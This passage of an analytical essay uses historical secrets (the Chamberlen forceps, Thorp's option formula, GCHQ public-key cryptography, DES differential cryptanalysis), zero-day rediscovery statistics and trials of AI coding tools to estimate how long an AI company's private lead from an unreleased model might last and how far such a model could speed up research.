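Yet the family was willing to sell. In 1670 Hugh went to Paris to find a buyer and tried to prove the method on a patient with severe rickets. He failed, ruptured her uterus and killed her. Gooch reports in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* that a man named Kemble later found a trapdoor in the family's old house in Essex, with two bags of instruments hidden beyond it. A petition to the House of Commons, found with the instruments, hinted that the secret was for sale. Presumably the Chamberlens thought a large enough payment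 would be worth more than continued private use.

It is hard to say when the secret ended. White dates general knowledge of the forceps to the first half of the eighteenth century, after two doctors, Chapman and Giffard, had introduced a straight version. But according to a discussion of *The Principles and Practice of Obstetric Medicine*, there is strong reason to believe that another practitioner, Drinkwater, had forceps well before 1725. He may have learned the secret from somebody or reinvented the instrument. On any of these dates, the Chamberlens' lead lasted most of a century. Roonhuysen invented a secret lever for the same purpose, and he and those he let into the secret profited from it for nearly as long, according to a 1782 review of Herbiniaux's *A Treatise on Different Laborious Deliveries and on Polypi of the Uterus*.

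Despite many years of practice, the family does not seem to have developed a much better instrument. The hidden bags held several different specimens, so somebody had experimented. But Donaldson calls the original forceps crude, and the French doctor Levret made an important improvement by adding a curve to fit the mother's pelvis. *Transactions of the American Association of Obstetricians and Gynæcologists* dates this to 1747, less than fifteen years after descriptions of forceps were published in 1733 and 1734. Secrecy had limited the work to a few relatives, but after publication any doctor in Europe could try to improve the design.

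### Thorp's option formula

The mathematician Edward Thorp worked out how to beat casinos at blackjack by counting cards, then turned to share options and warrants. An option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a warrant is a similar right that a company issues on its own shares. Anyone who can value these rights can buy underpriced ones, sell overpriced ones and offset most of the risk by trading the shares themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beating the odds* (2017), Thorp explained his hedging technique in a book in 1967 and used it in 1969 in what may have been the first hedge fund, later called Princeton Newport Partners.

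Thorp published the general technique but not his formula for pricing options. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, writes that he had pricing models before Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published theirs, and that his goal was "not to be published but to beat the market". Black and Scholes published in 1973, so the fund had at most four years to trade on a formula that the academic literature lacked.

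The fund did consistently better than stock averages and was soon turning away anyone with less than $10 million to invest. By 1975 Thorp was a millionaire. His published technique and his skill accounted for some of this success, and the small market limited what the formula could add. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie 2003) describes the market in options and other derivatives as tiny in 1970. By the end of 2002, derivatives contracts worth $165.6 trillion were outstanding. Much of the business in which an option formula could make money developed only after the formula was public.

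Princeton Newport kept making money after its secret was out. It ran for another fifteen years and closed in 1988, according to *Putting the Cards on the Table* (2011), an interview with Thorp. By then, prosecutors had charged his partners in Princeton with fraud.

Thorp also moved on to a new method, statistical arbitrage, making about a million trades a year that averaged $54,000 each. His *Statistical Arbitrage Part II* traces that venture to a former student he hired in 1973, when the fund was expanding. The option formula did not help him discover the new method, but trading profits helped pay for the people who worked on it. Any profitable firm can fund research this way, even without a secret.

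### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

With ordinary ciphers, two people who want to exchange secret messages must first agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in January 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks wrote down a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson followed with another in 1974.

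Outsiders made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method close to Williamson's in 1976. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ had held the general idea for about six years before others published it, and Cocks's method for about four. It made its earlier work public only in 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim as genuine.

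GCHQ got very little out of its head start. In a document of December 1977, nearly eight years after his first paper, Ellis wrote that the technique was "being considered for possible applications". He added that many people worried that an enemy could pose as a friendly correspondent. One answer to that worry is the digital signature, which Diffie and Hellman introduced along with public-key cryptography and which lets the recipient check who sent a message. Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the idea of signatures never occurred to the British, because people who secure a military do not run into the problems of private and business communication.

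Schneier also claims that the British did not see their discovery as a way to manage keys. This probably goes too far, since Ellis's own 1987 history of the work starts with the burden of supplying armed forces with keys. But Schneier's broader explanation is plausible. Public-key cryptography is most valuable to people who have never met, and GCHQ's users belonged to organisations that could send a courier.

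One secret did lead to another inside the agency, where Ellis's papers inspired Cocks, according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics website. As with Ferrari and the cubic formula, the earlier result gave a colleague something to build on. But nearly four years passed between Ellis's first paper and Cocks's method, while the open community took about one year to get from Diffie and Hellman's article to RSA. The comparison is rough, because Diffie and Hellman had been working on the problem before they published, but it gives no sign that secrecy helped.

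### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted as a national standard in 1977. Its designers knew of a powerful unpublished attack on ciphers. One of them, Don Coppersmith, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew the attack by 1974 and called it the T attack.

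The method is now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker has the target machine encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way, then tracks the difference between them. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each of which mixes in part of the secret key. Both messages get the same key, so the key cancels out of the difference. The remaining difference depends on small lookup tables called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four.

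If an S-box spread differences evenly, each of the 16 possible output differences would come from two of the 32 possible input pairs. In one DES S-box, eight of the 32 pairs produce the same output difference. An attacker who combines enough of these likely outcomes can predict the difference near the end of the encryption and work out parts of the key from the cases where the prediction holds.

Knowing this, IBM's team designed the S-boxes to make such predictions unreliable. No output difference may come from more than eight of the 32 pairs, and the wiring between rounds forces an attacker to predict several S-boxes correctly at once. The attacker's best remaining pattern works once in about 234 tries for every two rounds. The attack has to match twelve rounds, so it works once in about 234^6, or 160 trillion, tries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir eventually estimated that they would need the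 same number of chosen messages. Coppersmith considers the attack infeasible because somebody would have to make the target machine encrypt all those messages.

The team kept the attack secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government. The attack worked against many ciphers, and disclosing it would have weakened the country's advantage in cryptography. Because the team did not explain the design, outsiders suspected that it hid a deliberate weakness.

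The lead lasted about 16 years. Biham and Shamir began work on differential cryptanalysis in 1988, and descriptions of it appeared from 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes how to break DES reduced from 16 rounds to eight in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key.

Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own design, and he says he has strong opinions about it. But he cites outside support for his account, a 1976 Stanford report that recovered several of the design rules from the published tables long before anyone outside could have explained what the rules were for.

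It is unknown what the NSA did with the attack or whether knowing it led to the discovery of others. According to the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since, and Coppersmith did not answer. By 1994 Mitsuru Matsui had found a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, that needs less text. Coppersmith describes a design rule that would have protected DES better against linear cryptanalysis, and recalls that the team did not use it. So knowledge of the first attack had probably not led IBM to the second by the time it settled the design in 1974. Outsiders found the second attack within about four years of the first one's publication.

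### Use without compounding

| Case | Private use | Gain | Length of the lead | What ended it | Did use speed the next discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic equation | Winning public contests | Fame for Tartaglia, defeat for Fior | About 20 years to the first rediscovery, 30 to print | Tartaglia's rediscovery, then Cardano's book | No, but study of the formula led to the quartic |
| Forceps | Paid deliveries | A large practice and a fortune | Roughly a century | Unclear: a leak or reinvention | Little sign of it |
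| Option formula | Trading | Part of a successful fund's profits | At most four years of the fund's life | Black and Scholes's article | Only by helping to pay for research |
| Public-key cryptography | Almost none | Very little | About six years for the idea | Diffie and Hellman's article | No, but Ellis's papers led to Cocks's method |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Strengthening DES, perhaps codebreaking | A cipher that resisted the attack | About 16 years | Rediscovery by outsiders | Unknown after 1974 |

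Premise 2 is therefore false as a general rule. Tartaglia, the Chamberlens, Thorp and IBM all benefited directly from results they had not published, and each could use the secret alone. GCHQ could not, because a cipher meant for communication between strangers has little value until they adopt it.

The cases support Premise 1 better, since independent rediscovery ended or broke at least four of the five leads. But that count probably overstates how common rediscovery is. GCHQ released its papers and Coppersmith told his story only after outsiders had published the same ideas. If no outsider had found differential cryptanalysis, the people who knew about it would have had little reason to discuss it. A secret that no rival found, and that nobody left hidden behind a trapdoor, cannot appear in such a list. The leads that lasted longest are the most likely to be missing, and only counted records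 can begin to show how many are.

The evidence that secret results led to further advances is weaker than the evidence that they were used, but most of it suggests that they did. Ferrari and Cocks each built a new result on an earlier secret one, and Thorp's profits helped pay for later research. None of these secrets could itself do research. The cubic formula helped Ferrari solve the quartic because the quartic reduces to a cubic, but it would not have helped him with a problem in optics. An AI model that can write code and run experiments might speed up many lines of work at once, including work on its successor. Engelbart's team, which used its own computer tools to build new ones, is a closer precedent than any of the five cases, but it publicly showed its work to a thousand people.

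A company that profits from an unreleased model is doing what the Chamberlens did for generations with their secret forceps. If there is a break with history, it is that the company can use the model to develop the next one faster.

Secrecy also seems to have slowed further discovery in several of these cases, because it kept the number of people working on the problem small. Matsui and the inventors of RSA made their advances within a few years of somebody else's publication. Levret made his within fifteen years of one, after the family had kept the forceps to itself for much longer. A company with an unreleased model may be able to avoid this slowdown by running many copies of the model in secret, though this helps only if the copies can do the kind of work outsiders would have done.

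## Counted records: how often rivals find the same thing and how fast secrets spread

To calculate a base rate for private leads, a forecaster needs to know how many leads there were and how many of them a rival ended. The best-known figures on multiple discovery give only the second number.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* gives its length as 148 and quotes their remark that it "could be extended considerably". Merton had collected 261 examples by 1961, according to a post on the blog (Roughly) Daily. Such examples show that multiple discovery is not particularly rare, but not how often it happens. The 148 would be about half of all comparable discoveries if there had been 300, but about one in 200 if there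 had been 30,000. The total is also little help in judging how long leads last. Del Ferro found the cubic formula about twenty years before Tartaglia, and Cocks was about four years ahead of the inventors of RSA, but each pair would add one to such a list.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom came closer to a rate in *Competition in Science* (1974) by surveying probability samples of American scientists in the formal, physical and biological sciences. More than 60% had lost the race to publish a discovery at least once, and about a third were concerned that it would happen to their current work. These figures describe careers, but a forecaster needs the rate for individual results. If a scientist publishes 20 results, and each has the same independent chance of a rival publishing it first, a 4.5% chance per result would produce the 60% figure. With 50 results, less than 2% would be enough. So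 most scientists can lose a race at some point even if most results never have a close rival.

Hagstrom found that scientists who publish a lot and are often cited are more likely to have someone else publish their result first. Having more results would explain part of this, but they may also choose problems that many others are working on.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how much teams lose when a rival finishes first, which neither of these counts covers. It studies structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a shared repository, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein used the deposits to identify teams that had raced to solve the same structure, including some that never published a paper. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped*, they analysed more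 than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017. The losing teams were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21% fewer citations. In a 2023 draft, Hill and Stein reported that losing made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, and they concluded that the contests are not winner-take-all.

So a structural biologist who withheld a finished result would risk losing about a fifth of its citations, with no income from private use to offset the loss. The true loss could be larger, because the data omit teams that gave up before depositing anything. Hill and Stein studied only races, so their figures don't measure how often a project has a rival.

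### What firms find out about each other

Industrial firms are a closer match for an AI company. For a 1985 study of how fast industrial information leaks, the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew the details of a new product or process, including how it worked, within about a year. A firm's rivals will therefore usually know about a three-year project by the time it is half finished.

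The one-year figure covers both products and processes. Rivals probably learn about processes more slowly, since buyers cannot take them apart, so a year may be too short for a model that its owner uses only internally. Rivals also need time to build what they have learned about, so in the two-company example the rival could start copying after about a year but would reach the leader's level later.

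Citations give some idea of that further delay. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long firms and universities took to cite each other's work, using mainly the most common lag. That lag was 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology passing between the same firms. These lags can't be added to Mansfield's, because they are measured from a different starting point and a citation appears only when the citing work does. But they suggest that firms take years to build on one another's results even when nobody is hiding them.

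Firms rely heavily on secrecy, even if details leak within about a year. In a 1994 survey for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked 1,478 research and development laboratories in American manufacturing how their firms protected the profits from their inventions. Firms tended to emphasise secrecy and lead time most, and in most industries they emphasised patents least.

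These answers are compatible with Mansfield's figures if a year or so without competition is very valuable. Firms may also put most of their effort into the secrets that are easiest to keep, while an average like Mansfield's includes information they hardly tried to hide. The survey recorded which methods firms relied on, not how much money each secret made or how long it lasted. But it is strong evidence against applying premise 2 to industry, because managers who gained little from private leads would have had no reason to give secrecy and lead time so much weight.

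During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered applicants to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, and it lifted the orders together when the war ended. Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that firms that received the orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. An earlier version, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross 2019), concluded that the orders kept the technology out of the public domain, but also seemed to restrict commercial use and to reduce and delay inventions that built on the secret ones.

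ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) highlights Gross's finding that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. An inventor who applied in 1940 could have had to stay silent for five years, while one who applied in 1945 had to wait only a few months, so longer secrecy may have reduced later use of the invention. But the inventions from the two years could have differed in other ways. Citation counts also leave out anyone who reinvented a secret device without knowing about the original.

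The wartime programme indicates that legally enforced secrecy can last for years, longer than Mansfield's firms usually kept their secrets. But it is a poor guide to the profits from secrecy, because the orders made the inventions harder to sell. An AI company, by contrast, can choose what to keep secret and use it immediately.

### Software flaws that the vendor does not know about

A security flaw in a program is most useful to an attacker while the vendor is unaware of it. Whoever finds one can write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break into computers. Governments keep some flaws secret for spying, but that leaves their own citizens open to attack by anyone else who finds the same flaw. Whether a government should tell the vendor therefore depends partly on how often flaws are rediscovered, which security researchers have tried to measure.

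*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, analysed 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that came from an anonymous group it calls BUSBY. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. Three analysts searched public databases, mailing lists and other sources for signs that an outsider had found and disclosed the flaw behind each exploit. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public in March 2016. This makes the sample unusually valuable, because most historical records include only secrets that somebody eventually revealed.

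On average, 6.9 years passed between BUSBY's discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders typically disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the stockpile over one year and 0.87% over 90 days. After finding a suitable flaw, BUSBY took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, so a few weeks of extra work could produce an exploit that stayed useful for years.

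These figures could be too high or too low. Somebody removed 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive before RAND received the data, and if those were still in use, the remaining sample makes secrets look shorter-lived than they were. Any outside disclosure that the analysts missed would make them look longer-lived. More importantly, Ablon and Bogart could detect only public disclosures. If a foreign intelligence agency found the same flaw and also kept quiet, BUSBY had lost its private lead, but the data would still show the flaw as secret.

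Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used vendors' records instead. They examined 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox web browsers, the Android phone operating system, and the OpenSSL encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it, which was true of 340 flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

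An earlier version of the paper had higher figures, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017) then acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that some of the supposed rediscoveries in Chrome were repeat reports from one person, or duplicates that Google's automatic testing system produced by itself. The revision removed these and lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

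### Why the two estimates differ

The corrected yearly rates for the three largest programs are still two to four times Ablon and Bogart's, and the difference over short periods is much greater. Within one month of the first report, someone else had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android flaws. Outsiders disclosed less than 1% of BUSBY's flaws in three months.

One reason is that the researchers counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted a match when any two parties found the same flaw, such as two hobbyists, or a hobbyist and Google's security team. Ablon and Bogart counted a match only when one private group knew of a flaw and the public then learned of it.

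The two datasets also contained different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues' data consisted of flaws that people had reported to vendors, which favours flaws that are easy to find in programs that many people examine. BUSBY's specialists chose flaws that they could turn into working exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups may look for different flaws from public bug hunters and search in different ways. Automatic tests, which feed a program junk data until it crashes, often find different flaws from those an expert finds by hand.

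Some of the matches in the vendors' records may not have been fully independent, because bug hunters follow each other's work. When a well-known researcher reports several flaws in one component, others start looking there. Fior's boast about cubic equations similarly led Tartaglia to work on them. The reports also came from companies with reward programmes, which probably draw more people into the search.

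The vendors' records also understate the true rate in other ways. Once a vendor has repaired a flaw, people have little reason to report it again, so the count stops after a few weeks or months. For open-source projects, it may stop within seven days. Vendors also fail to record some duplicates. Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years until two groups found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

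The best evidence on the flaws a government holds would be its own stockpile. Herr and colleagues mention a leak of NSA hacking tools that contained five serious flaws, one of which somebody else had already found. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they advise treating the figure sceptically because outsiders don't know how typical the five were.

Ablon and Bogart's sample is the better comparison for a private lead because it follows secrets that the holder was trying to keep. Herr and colleagues' data are more useful for understanding what happens when many people search the same place.

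### From a yearly rate to a private period

We can convert a yearly rediscovery rate into an expected private period if we assume that every secret has the same chance p of being rediscovered each year, however long its holder has already kept it. The share of secrets still private after n years is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average private period is −1/ln(1 − p) years, which is close to 1/p when p is small.

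| Yearly rate | Source | Average private period | Still private after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% | Ablon and Bogart | 17 years | 74% |
| 10.8% | Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 9 years | 56% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 7 years | 51% |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 4 years | 29% |

The 5.76% yearly rate in the first row doesn't match the average life of 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart estimated from the same collection of exploits, which would require a constant rate of about 13.5% a year. The 5.76% is the median over one-year periods, and the rate varied so much that its standard deviation was larger than the median. The average life comes from a statistical model of the 127 exploits with complete dates. A forecaster who used only the yearly rate would expect secrets to last more than twice as long as one who used only the average life.

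The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. If people had kept reporting Android flaws a second time at the first month's rate of 13.9%, they would have reported 83% of them again within a year, but they reported only 21.9% again. Repairs explain some of the shortfall, because a flaw is no longer counted once it is fixed, but people also tend to find the easy flaws first. BUSBY's flaws show a milder version of this pattern. With a constant rate and an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter of them should have taken two years to become public, but they took only a year and a half.

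If some secrets are easier to find than others, a private lead is most at risk when it is new. A secret that has lasted a year is probably one of the harder ones to find, so it is likely to last longer than a new one. An average of seven or 17 years doesn't describe either new or year-old secrets very well.

### Which past leads to compare

Counts of scientific multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person or group, are the weakest basis for a forecast about AI. They measure how often ideas recur, but even a complete list with a reliable rate would not show what the first discoverer earned before the second arrived. Hill and Stein did measure a reward, but only the one for publishing first.

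Holders of industrial processes and software flaws did use them in private, but the secrecy lasted about a year for Mansfield's firms and many years for BUSBY's exploits. The difference probably depends on whether rivals are looking for the same thing. Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the small overlap in their data. Software may contain so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one, or the flaws may be very hard to find. The first explanation hardly applies to AI companies, which all want models that are good at much the same work. They are more like structural biologists racing to solve the same protein structure, so a rediscovery rate of 5.76% a year is probably too low for them.

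The cost of building a leading model has the opposite effect. Anyone with a computer can look for flaws in a browser, but few organisations can afford to train such a model, so fewer rivals can rediscover an advance. Mansfield's firms are probably the better match, since a manufacturer also tends to have a limited number of competitors for the same customers. His one-year figure is a reasonable starting point for how long rivals take to learn how an advance works. A forecaster should then add the time they need to build their own version. The figure is a single average from a study published in 1985, so the uncertainty around it should be wide.

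None of these reference classes includes an advance that speeds up work on its own successor. Having an exploit or the dye process does little to help its owner find the next one. The monthly gain from such a secret therefore stays roughly steady or declines, and a forecaster who relies only on these cases will assume the same of an AI model.

That assumption affects estimates of how much a private lead is worth while it lasts, but not of how soon a rival reaches the same result through its own research. If the industrial record points to a lead of 12 months, a forecaster can keep that figure for an AI company. How much the company gains in those months depends on its acceleration factor, which the forecaster has to estimate from evidence about AI models.

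## Experiments: does access to a better model speed up research?

Premise 4 is that using an AI model can speed up the development of its successor. An early randomised trial of AI tools suggested the opposite. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers of open-source software. They listed 246 real tasks from projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

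The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, an acceleration factor of about 0.84. The conditions were hard for AI because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, had strict standards and were already familiar to the developers. The models are also long out of date, so the slowdown no longer applies. But the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a reason to be wary when staff at AI companies report how much faster they have become.

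METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, which gives speed-up factors of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both estimates are compatible with no speed-up.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. More of them refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they left out some tasks for the same reason. One left out tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred more people. Some developers also ran several AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) at once and found it hard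 to say how long any one task had taken.

Some of this had started in the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

The missing people and tasks are probably those for which AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) describes an attempt to adjust for them. Using assumptions that deliberately favour high values, the adjustment raises the estimated overall speed-up from about 6% to about 20%. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", but the trial method is "now unreliable".

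### Whole projects and single tasks

Fixing a program is only part of AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research questions. They took two questions from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data going into a certain type of model. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional computing for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

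The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help beyond a fix to the software that controlled them. This surprised the study's collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The papers were much worse than the engineering, and the graders gave them two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents began with ideas similar to the authors' own but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI models reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half their credit unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did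 about as badly on one of the questions, although it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews and other records so outsiders could check their interpretation. Bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low.

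But the experiment tested whether an agent could replace a researcher, which is more than premise 4 requires. A company gains speed if agents do the engineering while its researchers choose the experiments, even if every paper the agents write alone is bad. METR similarly wrote, in its review of a risk report from Anthropic, that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

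Agents do much better when somebody else has set the goal and the method of scoring. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model, without failing any correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

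The figure of 52 measures how much faster the finished code runs than the starting code, not how much sooner a research project ends, so it is not an acceleration factor. It also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. Comparing the models is more useful, because they all did the same task.

Anthropic also gave agents an open problem from AI safety, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment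 had no comparable score to improve, which may explain much of the difference between the two experiments' results.

### Where the gains get lost

Two observational studies followed programmers in their ordinary work, where nobody assigned AI tools at random. METR (2026) notes that such evidence is cheap to collect and covers many kinds of task, but typically suffers from selection effects. In these two studies, programmers may have started using AI just as they were about to become more productive anyway.

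*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen to 2.09 times their level in early 2025. The main estimate of AI's contribution is lower, at 1.46 times, because it compares developers with their own past and removes changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of which could have been due to chance.

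The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, so there was probably no sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues could not measure what the extra code was worth, and they caution that pull requests are only a proxy for productivity.

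*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the effects of AI tools further towards the finished product. It used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tools, from autocomplete to independent agents, raised the number of commits (saved batches of code changes) by 180%. The number of projects each developer worked on rose by 50%, and the number of finished software versions by only 30%. More new apps appeared in several large app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

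Some of the increase in commits may occur because developers tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues checked this by applying the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting increase of 23%. The effect of AI tools is much larger, so this tendency cannot explain most of it. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a finished version. Extra code can replace very little of that work. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

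A private lead also depends on whether a better model helps more than a good one. Demirer and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Among the earliest users of Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise. A separate study by He and colleagues could not confirm the pattern at the company they studied, because a made-up launch date appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

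### From a faster task to faster research

Suppose AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/k, so the overall acceleration factor is

1/((1 − p) + p/k).

If AI speeds up 60% of the work tenfold, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, a speedup of about 2.2 times. Even if that 60% took no time, the speedup would be only 2.5 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar limit from economics, where fully automating tasks that account for a share s of spending multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − s).

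| Share of work that AI speeds up | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

Making 90% of the work three times as fast speeds up research as much as making 60% of it instant. In the two-company example, six months of private use with research running 2.2 times as fast would widen the capability gap from six months to about 13. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the work.

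The formula gives a smaller speed-up than the earlier calculation based on Hanson's objection, in which speeding up half the leader's progress tenfold made overall progress 5.5 times as fast. In that calculation, the two contributions added up because outside ideas kept arriving whether or not the company had finished its own work. Within a project, every necessary step has to be finished, so speeding up half the work tenfold makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast.

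AI can also create work. If checking its output adds a tenth of the original project time, the speedup factor drops from 2.2 to 1.8. If checking takes more time than the AI saves, the factor falls below one.

The share p would rise if AI could take over the steps that still slow researchers down. One is review, if researchers can trust an automated reviewer enough to stop checking its work. Another is choosing the next experiment, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did badly.

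Anthropic has tested models on such decisions, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. So AI may already be useful for catching some mistakes, but the test gives little reason to leave the decisions entirely to AI.

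Waiting for computers also limits p. If a training run takes two weeks, writing its code in an hour instead of a day saves less than a day. Researchers can work on something else while they wait, but only if they have enough chips to test the additional ideas.

### Private models against public ones

Most of these studies compare people who use AI with people who do not, but an AI company's rivals use AI too. Suppose a private model speeds up 60% of research work tenfold, while the best model on sale speeds up the same work fourfold. Research as a whole then goes 2.2 times as fast with the private model and 1.8 times as fast with the public one, so the leader works only about 1.2 times as fast as a rival who uses the public model. Over six months, the leader gains about two months on that rival, measured at the speed of research without AI. Against a rival without AI, the leader would gain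 about seven months.

However, a developer may deliberately make its public model worse at AI research. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research. An experiment with a restricted public model may understate what the developer can do with an unrestricted version, and a rival who buys access to the public model also gets less help than the developer does.

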